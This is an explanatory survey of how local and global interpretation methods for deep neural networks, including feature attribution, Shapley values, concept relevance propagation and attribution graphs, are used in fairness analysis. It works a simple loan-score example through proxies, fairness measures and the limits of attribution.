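# Local and Global Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks in Fairness Analysis

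## Neural networks, protected attributes and measures of fairness

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application or chest X-ray, into an output, such as a credit score or diagnosis, through a long series of simple calculations. Lenders, employers and hospitals use these networks to help make decisions about people. Fairness analysis examines whether a network discriminates by gender, race or another protected attribute, which is a characteristic that should not affect a decision, by law or ethics. Some analyses need only the network's decisions and a record of who received them. Others rely on interpretation, which can be local (explaining why the network gave one particular output) or global (explaining what it has learned).

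### What a network computes

A neural network consists of layers. The first receives the input as a list of numbers, for instance an applicant's income and years in work, or the brightness of every pixel in a scan. Each later layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The output is the neuron's activation for that input. In an image network, a neuron applies the same weights at every position and so outputs a map of numbers; engineers also call such a neuron a filter or channel. Together, a layer's activations form a vector, the layer's representation of the input.

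Training sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with known answers, adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many times. No one assigns a meaning to any neuron during training. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe a medical network whose second-to-last layer holds a set of learned features. The final layer gives each feature a weight and adds them up into an output such as a probability of disease. Because the features have no labels, no one can look up whether a patient's race is among them.

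The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while interpretation mostly uses gradients with respect to the inputs or activations.

A loan score small enough to check by hand makes this concrete:

s = 2 × income − 1 × postcode

Income is standardised, so 0 is the average and one unit is one standard deviation. Postcode is 1 for applicants from one district and 0 for applicants from another. A single neuron without the non-linear step could compute this score. Its weights, 2 and −1, are also its gradients, so an extra unit of income always adds two points and moving from postcode 0 to postcode 1 always subtracts one. In a deep network the gradients differ from one input to the next, because the non-linear steps set the outputs of some neurons to zero for some inputs.

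### How a network can discriminate without the protected attribute

The formula contains no protected attribute. Suppose that the applicants come from two groups, A and B, equal in size and in income, and that 80% of group B but only 20% of group A live in postcode 1. The postcode term then averages 0.8 in group B and 0.2 in group A. Because the formula deducts a point for living in postcode 1, group B's average score is 0.6 lower, even though two applicants with the same income and postcode receive the same score whatever their group.

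If the lender approves every score above zero, applicants in postcode 0 need an above-average income, and those in postcode 1 need an income more than half a standard deviation above the average. If incomes follow the same normal distribution in both postcodes, the lender approves 50% of applicants in postcode 0 and about 31% in postcode 1. As a result, it approves 46% of group A and 35% of group B.

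Postcode here is a proxy, an input that is not itself a protected attribute but is correlated with one. Deleting the protected attribute from the data, an approach called "fairness through unawareness", leaves the proxies in place. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this approach in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because the remaining features usually contain redundant encodings, which are other ways of predicting the deleted attribute.

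Names and addresses can indicate a person's race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tests language models on voter files from Florida and North Carolina in which voters had stated their own race. Working from names, the models reached up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the established statistical method, which combines surname with place of residence.

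Language models can also infer ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added cultural markers, such as languages and leisure activities, to nameless résumés and asked language models to infer who the applicant was. On the F1 score, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. Their inferences about ethnicity depended almost wholly on the languages listed. For gender, the score with language as the only marker was 0.474, practically the same as with no marker, and it rose only with leisure and extracurricular activities, where several weak cues combined into a strong one. Since the researchers chose the markers themselves, the scores show how well models can exploit such cues but are weaker evidence of how often real résumés contain them.

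Some proxies are hard to recognise even for someone looking for them. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines German résumés written by language models, from which the researchers had removed explicit identifiers and gendered wording. A simple classifier using only word frequencies still predicted gender with high accuracy for texts from ChatGPT and Gemini, and with moderate accuracy for those from Qwen 3. Most of the signal came from the choice between synonyms that are each formally neutral, so a recruiter would have no reason to suspect any particular word.

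### Unequal decisions and unequal accuracy

A neural network may reject people from one group more often than people from another. It may also be less accurate for one group, a fault that has different causes. The review *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019; published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2021) treats unequal decisions as a problem in allocating jobs, loans and other opportunities, and unequal accuracy as a problem in the quality of a service.

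An audit of three systems that classify faces by gender found error rates as high as 34.7% for women with darker skin and at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin. The usual explanation is that training minimises the total error, so a network that cannot fit everyone fits the majority. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports results that only partly support this explanation. It evaluates a risk model by its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.901 for White patients, who were more numerous in the data, and 0.870 for Black patients. Men also outnumbered women, but the AUC was 0.892 for men and 0.900 for women, a difference within the margin of error.

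Du and colleagues then divide unequal decisions by where an analyst can find the bias. In some cases, the bias can be traced to input features, as with the score above or a loan model that marks down certain postcodes. In other cases, no input feature plausibly explains the bias, and it is visible only in the network's internal representations. Images are the standard example, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

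Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task that radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. To find the cue, the team tested body-mass index alone, which gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build, which reached only 0.65. Removing any one patch of the image made little difference, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Performance also stayed high when the images were filtered to leave only fine texture, with no discernible anatomy. The information the networks used was spread across the image, so a list of suspicious inputs would not have helped.

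The division reflects convenience more than mechanism, since everything in a representation must come from the input. The German résumés fall between the categories because their words are readable features, but each carries only a little of the signal. Unequal accuracy can also occur together with the other problems. The laboratory magazine CLP reported that a Harvard team found four AI models for cancer pathology could infer patients' demographics from tissue slides and also differed in accuracy by gender, race and age.

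Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from medical images. But a network that diagnoses disease may encode race in its representation without using it, because the final layer may combine the features in a way that ignores race. Glocker and colleagues' central point is that the presence of a protected attribute in the penultimate layer is not sufficient evidence that the prediction depends on it.

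### Measures of fairness

Whether decisions are unequal depends on what one compares. In an example separate from the loan score, a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and approved | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and approved | 5 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 45% | 30% |
| Approval rate among the qualified | 80% | 80% |

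Demographic parity requires that groups receive favourable decisions at similar rates. Analysts often test it by dividing the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the other group's, and the result should be at least 0.8. Here the ratio is 30/45, or about 0.67, so the lender fails the test. The loan score also fails, with a ratio of 35/46, or about 0.76.

The figure of 0.8, which is best read as a convention in fairness research, comes from American employment law. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that combats job discrimination, follows guidelines from 1978 and generally treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting made the applicant pool atypical. An employer can also justify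 a procedure by showing that it is valid for the job. Feldman and colleagues brought the ratio into machine learning with *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still uses it. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects that computer scientists have mistaken a rule of thumb for the legal doctrine. The doctrine itself is now in dispute, and in June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional.

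Equality of opportunity requires that qualified members of each group receive favourable decisions at similar rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who introduced it, gave the example that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one. The lender in the table meets this requirement because it approves 80% of qualified applicants in both groups (40 of 50 in group A and 24 of 30 in group B). Equalised odds, a stricter measure, also compares approval rates for unqualified applicants. The lender narrowly fails it, approving 5 of 50 (10%) in group A and 6 of 70 (8.6%) in group B. Its decisions are slightly more accurate for group B, with 88 correct against 85 for group A.

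Hardt and colleagues have two objections to demographic parity, and the table shows both. First, demographic parity can rule out a perfect decision-maker. A lender that approved exactly the qualified applicants would approve 50 from group A and 30 from group B, a ratio of 0.6, which is worse than before. Second, a careless lender can satisfy demographic parity. Approving six more unqualified applicants from group B would raise the ratio to 36/45, exactly 0.8, without helping any qualified applicant.

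Both objections depend on knowing who is qualified. That information often comes from labels in old records, and if past discrimination shaped those records, equality of opportunity reproduces their bias. Du and colleagues therefore consider demographic parity useful where reliable labels are missing, and they name employment, credit and criminal justice as such areas.

The two measures can also conflict in practice. Du and colleagues trained a small network on census data to predict who has a high income, with gender as the protected attribute. The ratio of favourable outcomes was 0.386 in the data and 0.347 in the network's predictions, so the network had widened the gap. Reweighting the training examples raised the ratio to 0.654 but slightly widened the gap in opportunity, from 9.4 to 10.6 percentage points. Another method nearly closed both gaps while lowering accuracy by about two points,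 so conflict between the measures is common but not inevitable.

Individual fairness starts from persons instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. Formally, let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, from 0 for no relevant difference upwards, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions for person x. The condition is

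D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision D can be the difference in the chance of approval, so two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in that chance by at most ten percentage points.

Whether the treatment is fair then depends on d. For example, suppose two loan applicants both have an income of 0.3, but the one in postcode 0 scores 0.6 and gets the loan, while the one in postcode 1 scores −0.4 and does not. If only income is relevant, their distance is zero and the treatment is unfair. If postcode is a legitimate sign of credit risk, they are not similar and the condition may hold. Dwork and colleagues expect the measure of similarity to come from outside, for example from a regulator, and concede that obtaining it is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

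Their framework also shows that individual fairness yields demographic parity when the two groups as a whole lie close together under d. If d compares applicants only by income, groups A and B in the loan example are identical, so any individually fair rule would approve them at equal rates. In the table, 50 of one group and 30 of the other are qualified, so individual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity if the similarity measure tracks qualification.

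Demographic parity and equality of opportunity share a limitation that Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. Both are "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the decisions, the outcomes and group membership, and not on the features or how the model combines them. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations which call for different judgements of fairness can produce exactly the same statistics. A similar problem arises in the loan example, where a score that ignored postcode and took 0.6 points from every member of group B would produce the same gap in average scores as the score that penalises postcode 1. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to find out what the score depends on. Hardt and colleagues warn that this step brings in subjective interpretation or assumptions about particular features, which their own measure was designed to avoid.

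## What local and global interpretation each explain

Local interpretation explains why a model gave a particular output for one input. Global interpretation explains what a trained model has learned. In fairness analysis, that mostly means the concepts in its internal representations. A concept is a property people can name, such as "striped" or "female".

The loan score, s = 2 × income − 1 × postcode, is simple enough to interpret both locally and globally. The earlier applicant with an income of 0.3 in postcode 1 scored −0.4, because income contributed +0.6 and postcode −1. These two numbers explain the applicant's rejection. They are a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction. The weights 2 and −1 apply to every applicant, so they describe the whole model. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*,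 note that deep networks usually have no such coefficients, so an explanation of one rejection may not hold for another.

### Scope and terms

Du and colleagues describe local interpretation as attributing a prediction to input features, and global interpretation as describing the concepts a network has learned. Each description specifies both how many inputs an explanation covers and what terms it uses. Zhang and colleagues treat these separately, and their scale of scope includes a "semi-local" range between local and global. For example, the rule "reject applicants in postcode 1 with an income below 0.5" follows from the loan score and explains the decisions for one group of applicants, but not for the rest.

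Scope and terms can vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | In terms of input features | In terms of internal concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **One input** | Feature attribution: income +0.6, postcode −1 | Concept relevance propagation: how much "fur" contributed to the prediction "dog" for one photograph |
| **All inputs** | Rule extraction: a decision tree that imitates the network | Concept activation vector: a direction in a layer that stands for "striped" |

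A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A concept activation vector is the direction that best separates examples of a concept from other examples.

When Zhang and colleagues sorted the literature this way, they found no explicit methods for explaining hidden neurons on a single input, though they thought existing attribution methods could easily be adapted to do so. Concept relevance propagation, which appeared in 2022, is one such adaptation.

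### Three senses of "global"

Researchers use "global" for three kinds of account. One is an average of many local explanations. An analyst computes feature attributions for thousands of applicants and reports the mean for each feature. The result covers many inputs but still explains scores in terms of input features, and the mean can mislead. Suppose a loan network subtracts one point from the scores of applicants under 30 in postcode 1 and adds one point to the scores of older applicants there. If the age groups are equal in size, the average attribution for living in postcode 1 is zero, although postcode changes all of their scores. If three quarters of the sample are under 30, the average is −0.5. Averaging absolute values gives 1 in both cases but hides who gains and who loses. SpRAy, a method that clusters local explanations instead of averaging them, could separate the two age groups.

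Another kind of global account is a simpler model that imitates the network. Some methods extract rules from the network's weights. The early KT algorithm takes one neuron at a time, sorts its yes-or-no inputs by the sign of their weights, and searches for combinations that are enough to switch the neuron on. Sorting reduces the number of combinations for n inputs from the order of 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ, which is still about 10³⁰ for 100 inputs. Other methods fit a decision tree to the network's outputs on many examples, without using the weights.

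For the loan score, a decision tree could reproduce every decision by splitting applicants by postcode, then approving incomes above 0 in postcode 0 and above 0.5 in postcode 1. The same tree would fit any other network that made the same decisions, whatever happened inside it, so the tree describes behaviour and not representations. A less exact imitation may even rely on the wrong input, such as surname when the network uses postcode and the two are closely correlated.

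For protected attributes, the most important kind of global interpretation describes the concepts in the network's representations. If gender or race is not among the inputs, it will not appear by name in averaged attributions or a decision tree, even if the network represents it. Finding a concept in the representations is not evidence that any decision depends on it, as Glocker and colleagues cautioned about chest X-rays.

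### Concept methods that combine scopes

Some methods do not fit neatly into one cell of the table. One well-known test measures how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to the concept "striped". It calculates a derivative for each zebra photograph and then summarises the derivatives for the whole class, so photographs with opposite sensitivities can offset one another. Zhang and colleagues class the test as global attribution, although its result applies only to photographs of zebras and not to every input. The test scores a direction inside the network, whereas an attribution map of a single image scores pixels, so the two differ in more than scope, which Zhang and colleagues hold to be the only difference.

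*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) fits a separate concept vector to each image. Each vector contains the weights for which the weighted sum of a layer's channels best reproduces the outline of a concept, such as a car, in that image. The vector describes one input in internal terms, but it is not a local interpretation as defined above because it does not explain an output. Comparing many of these vectors can show that nearby and distant cars form separate clusters, or that cars overlap with trucks. A single vector for "car" hides this structure, and training sets of only 50 to 100 images are enough to average out the smaller sub-concepts. Similarly, a single direction for "woman" might fit some groups of women better than others.

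### Concept relevance propagation

Attribution maps highlight the pixels that mattered for a prediction, but a person has to guess what the network found there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) address this weakness in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. In one example, a network estimates the ages of three people from photographs. All three maps highlight the eyes, but the concepts behind the predictions differ. The network relied on large irises and round eyes for the 3–7 age group, and on heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the group over 60.

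The method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score backwards through the network. A neuron j with relevance R(j) gives each of its inputs i a share

R(i←j) = R(j) × z(i,j) / z(j)

where z(i,j) is the input multiplied by its weight and z(j) is the sum of these products. For the rejected loan applicant, the products are 0.6 and −1, their sum is −0.4, and the starting relevance is also −0.4. Income therefore receives 0.6 and postcode −1, and the total stays the same.

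Concept relevance propagation adds a filter to this backward pass. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of selected channels and sets the rest to zero before continuing to the pixels. This produces a separate map for each selected channel, and the map's values sum to that channel's contribution to the prediction.

The researchers find out what a channel encodes by collecting the images in which it was most relevant to an output. They prefer these to the images that activate it most, because a channel can be active without helping the prediction. In one network, four channels with similar activations all responded to buttons. When the network recognised a remote control, the channels for round buttons supported that prediction and the one for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, these effects were almost reversed.

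Concept relevance propagation is local because it explains one prediction, but it does so using concepts drawn from images across a whole dataset. Achtibat and colleagues call this combination "glocal". Explaining a single case this way can also lead to a general finding. In a photograph of a safe, they traced part of the prediction to a watermark and to channels that detect written characters. They then searched for other images in which one of these channels was relevant and found similar watermarks in several more classes, including whistles, mops and screws. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers.

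Achtibat and colleagues tested whether non-experts could use such explanations. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the picture, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. With concept relevance propagation, participants recognised the influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. With integrated gradients, a common attribution method, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to guessing, yet these participants reported the highest confidence. All participants already knew about the border, so the task was easier than discovering an unknown bias.

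Naming the concepts still depends on human judgement. The researchers chose labels such as "red spot" by looking at the reference images. They mostly treated each channel as one concept, although they accepted that networks generally encode concepts in sets of channels.

### Attribution graphs

A language model reads text in small pieces, roughly words, and predicts the next one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace the steps behind one such prediction. They first trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the output of the model's layers of neurons using only a few active units at a time. Many of these units correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper calls the units features, but the alternative name "latents" avoids confusion with input features.

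For a given prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors and freeze the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, and the direct effects between latents become linear. The strength of a link from latent s to latent t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The incoming links add up to the total input of t. A pruning step typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

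One prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph had two main routes to this answer. One ran from the words "plays" and "sport" to latents for naming a sport, and the other ran from Jordan's name to latents about basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group of latents in the original model strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group, as the graph predicted.

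An attribution graph describes a model's internal computation, but only for a single input. A review by researchers from five organisations, which opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares these graphs to "execution traces". They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) aims to explain this.

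Ameisen and colleagues also examined connections that are the same for every prompt. Many of these were hard to interpret, because two latents that never activate together can still have a large weight between them. Their partial remedy multiplies each weight V by a measure of how the latents activate together:

V′(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a(s) × a(t)] / E[a(t)]

where E is the average over many texts. If s and t are never active together, the result is zero.

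Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used these adjusted connections to distinguish two latents that both appeared to stand for "green". Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, but only one changed the answer, from green to red, when suppressed. The other was connected to latents for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green. In a small test, adding the connections helped a language model pick out the influential latent from similar candidates. Its score improved from 0.457 to 0.381, where 0 means always ranking that latent first and 0.5 is guessing. Knowledge of the whole model thus helps to interpret a single prediction, though only modestly in this preliminary work.

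Later research moves from single prompts to sets of prompts. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reports that an experienced analyst takes about two hours to read one graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model labeled 1,000 graphs, but each label still applied to only one prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced predictions through the model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder. About 200 neurons almost completely accounted for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

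In a follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues group neurons that respond to similar words and promote similar outputs, averaging the similarity over all the prompts in which both neurons matter. The groups are semi-local because they hold for the chosen prompts. They are also built by averaging local explanations, so such averages can describe a model's neurons as well as its input features.

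### Tables, photographs and paragraphs

In a loan table, the suspect feature is a named column, so an analyst who sees an attribution of −1 for postcode can immediately check how postcode relates to race. In a photograph, no single pixel represents gender. A high attribution for a group of pixels identifies a region such as the eyes, but several different concepts may explain it, as with the three age predictions.

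Attributions for a paragraph are easier to read, but the cues to gender may be spread across many words. For a text like the German résumés, which contain many neutral synonyms, an attribution method might give each word a small score, and an analyst would have no obvious reason to add the scores up. If the network has combined the cues into one internal representation of gender, a concept-based method can measure their joint effect.

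To test for a concept chosen in advance, an analyst must already suspect it and have labelled examples of it. Attribution maps require neither, and Achtibat and colleagues consider this freedom to explore an advantage of local methods.

The type of data largely determines which terms are useful in an explanation, and the fairness question determines its scope. An auditor comparing approval rates between groups needs an explanation that covers many decisions, while a rejected applicant needs one that covers her own. Zhang and colleagues point out that EU data protection law gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions. Evidence that a network has learned the concept "female" does not establish that the concept affected a particular woman's application. If the network rejected her on the basis of a photograph or a cover letter, she needs an explanation of that single decision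 in terms of concepts. Du and colleagues' pairing of local interpretation with input features and global interpretation with concepts does not cover this case.

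## Explaining one decision and inferring discrimination from it

A rejected applicant wants to know why she did not get the loan. Her income is 0.5 and she lives in postcode 1, so her score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the lender approves only scores above zero. Analysts usually answer such questions with feature attribution, for which the best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. If the answer is that her postcode counted against her, and 80% of the applicants in that postcode belong to group B, she may conclude that the model discriminates. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, any of which can be false.

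### LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one applicant. The analyst makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. She then looks for the linear formula that best reproduces the outputs, by choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise

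Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum is over the copies z, where f(z) is the model's output, π(z) measures how close the copy is to the applicant, and the λ term keeps the weights small. The weights w are the explanation. The same linear formula gives the score of every copy of the loan applicant, so LIME recovers weights close to 2 for income and −1 for postcode. These weights are slopes that describe how the score would change with each feature near this applicant, not how much each feature added to the score.

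Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. In feature attribution, the players are the features and the proceeds are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. SHAP is the most widely used family of methods for computing them. The analyst starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected score. She repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the value of feature i as

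φ(i) = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known.

In the loan population, the average income is 0 and half of the applicants live in postcode 1, so the average score is −0.5. Revealing the applicant's income first raises the expected score from −0.5 to 0.5, and revealing her postcode then lowers it to 0. In the other order, the postcode lowers the expected score to −1 and the income raises it to 0. Either way, income contributes +1.0 and postcode −0.5. The contributions sum to 0.5, the difference between her score and the average. The lender rejected her despite her above-average score because its threshold is also 0.5 above the average. For linear models, Chen and colleagues give a shortcut that multiplies each feature's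 weight by the applicant's value minus the average: 2 × (0.5 − 0) for income and −1 × (1 − 0.5) for postcode.

The order in which the analyst reveals features matters when they interact. Suppose a model deducts one point only from applicants who are both under 30 and in postcode 1, and the analyst compares such an applicant with an older one in postcode 0. The feature she reveals last receives the whole deduction, so averaging over both orders gives each feature −0.5. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so for larger inputs the software averages over a sample of them.

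Integrated gradients follows the gradient along a path. The analyst picks a reference input x′, moves in a straight line from there to the applicant x, and averages the gradient on the way:

IG(j) = (x(j) − x′(j)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(j) [x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. The gradients of the loan score are 2 and −1 everywhere, so with the average applicant as the reference the result is again +1.0 and −0.5. The averaging helps when the gradient vanishes at the applicant herself. Suppose a model adds one point per unit of income up to an income of 1 and nothing beyond that. For an applicant with an income of 2, the gradient is zero, as if income had played no part. Between 0 and 2 the gradient is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is what income actually added.

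The effect attributed to a feature depends on the comparison. Living in postcode 1 lowers an applicant's score by half a point compared with the average applicant, but by a whole point compared with an applicant in postcode 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on assumptions like this choice of comparison, and that researchers should report them with every result. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

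### The argument from scores to discrimination

Du and colleagues give the argument in its plainest form. If surname and ZIP code are among the features that contribute most to a loan prediction, they write, one can assert that the model discriminates against a certain race. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The scores show what the model depends on.
2. A high-scoring feature stands for a protected attribute.
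3. The case is typical of the model's decisions.

Anyone can check these premises for the loan score, but for a deep network the analyst has to rely on the attribution scores.

### Whether the scores show what the model depends on

Contributions can be misread even in the loan score, because each one combines the effect of a feature with the applicant's distance from the reference. An applicant with average income receives a contribution of zero for income, although an extra unit would add two points. An applicant with below-average income receives a negative contribution, although earning more would raise her score. In a linear model, an analyst can recover the weight by dividing the contribution by the distance from the reference.

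Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that nothing similar works in general for richer models. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

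The theorem concerns an analyst who wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature, for instance whether it rises or falls. She may use any rule that turns attribution scores into an answer. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability that it stays silent when it is not. Over all models in a sufficiently rich class, the guaranteed values satisfy

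specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin weighted to land on "yes" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so it already reaches this limit.

The proof shows that any score is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant. Suppose income enters the model through a separate function g. Completeness and linearity then fix income's contribution at g(0.5) minus the average of g. One choice of g may rise at an income of 0.5 and another may fall there. Changing both functions only at incomes far from 0.5 can adjust their averages so that both contributions equal +1.0. The applicant should try to earn more under the first function but not under the second, yet her explanation is the same. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what an analyst can infer from them. Sarpong and Commey instead read it as a proof that no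 method can meet a few reasonable requirements at once.

A guarantee over all possible models is a strict standard, and explanation methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (one on credit approval) and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

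Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, trace the negative theorem to the generality of its assumptions, and their own results suggest when attribution is safer. They consider complete and linear methods that also give zero to unused features and respond smoothly to changes in the model. Such methods stay close to the gradient times the distance from the reference, and the error is at most

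(L × d / 2) × M

where M is the largest curvature of the model, d is the number of features and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. The loan score has no curvature, so the error is zero. A gently curved model with ten inputs may also be safe. For an image with thousands of pixels the bound permits large errors, which fits the poor results on images.

The scores correctly describe how this applicant came to differ from the average, but a fairness analyst usually wants to know what would have happened if the suspect feature had been different. She can find out by changing that feature and running the model again. With postcode 0, the rejected applicant would score 1.0 and get the loan. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated runs, which come with guarantees but can require a lot of computation. To find out whether changing ten pixels by 5% moves the output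 by more than 1%, they need roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90% without false alarms, and they must assume a limit on how fast the output can change.

The discussion so far concerns models that were not designed to hide discrimination. According to Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a developer can deliberately make a discriminatory model look fair when it is explained with methods such as LIME and SHAP.

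### Whether the feature stands for a protected attribute

Suppose the attribution scores are right and postcode did lower the applicant's score. Most residents of postcode 1 belong to group B, but postcode may also predict repayment for reasons unrelated to the group, such as flood damage to the homes that secure the loans. The contribution is −0.5 whether or not postcode has this other predictive value. Almost every useful feature correlates with some protected attribute, so correlation alone does not make a feature's contribution evidence of discrimination.

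Shapley values seem to offer a direct way to bring the protected attribute into the explanation. The analyst adds group membership to the list of features, although the model does not use it. The result depends on how she computes v(S), the expected score when only the features in S are known. The interventional (or marginal) version fills in the unknown features from the population at large, regardless of the known ones, which breaks the correlations between them. The observational (or conditional) version keeps those correlations by filling in only values that are likely given the known features.

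For the rejected applicant, the choice changes the result. If the analyst breaks the correlations, revealing the group changes nothing and group membership receives zero. If she keeps them and reveals first that the applicant belongs to group B, the expected score falls from −0.5 to −0.8, because 80% of group B live in postcode 1. Revealing the postcode then lowers it by only another 0.2. If she reveals the postcode first, the group adds nothing further. The average over both orders is −0.15 for group and −0.35 for postcode. The same calculation for an applicant from group A with the same income and postcode gives a different explanation:

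| | Income | Postcode | Group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken, either group | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Correlations kept, applicant from group B | +1.0 | −0.35 | −0.15 | +0.5 |
| Correlations kept, applicant from group A | +1.0 | −0.65 | +0.15 | +0.5 |

Chen and colleagues find both versions useful. The interventional version breaks the correlations and gives explanations that are "true to the model", while the observational version keeps them and gives explanations that are "true to the data". They trained a model on records from a lending website to predict default, then replaced applicants' highest-ranked features with average values. Rankings from the interventional version reduced the predicted risk far more than rankings from the observational version, which had spread credit to features that the model barely used. Breaking the correlations is therefore better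 for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

Chen and colleagues suggest using observational Shapley values, which keep the correlations between features, to detect bias. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body-mass index was not an input, but the observational method still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. An excluded protected attribute could receive credit in the same way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes the underlying debate about "indirect influence", which is over whether a feature should receive credit for what it reveals about other features or only if the model uses it.

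In the loan example, the observational version adds little to the audit. The −0.15 for group is half of the 0.3 points by which group B's average score falls below the population's, a gap an auditor can compute from the scores and group records. The number would also differ from zero if the lender used income alone and group B earned less, because it reflects any association between group and score, legitimate or not. Popoola and Sheppard call explanations fair if people with the same relevant features receive the same explanations whatever their protected attributes. The observational explanations in the last two rows of the table also violate this condition, although the model treated the two applicants identically.

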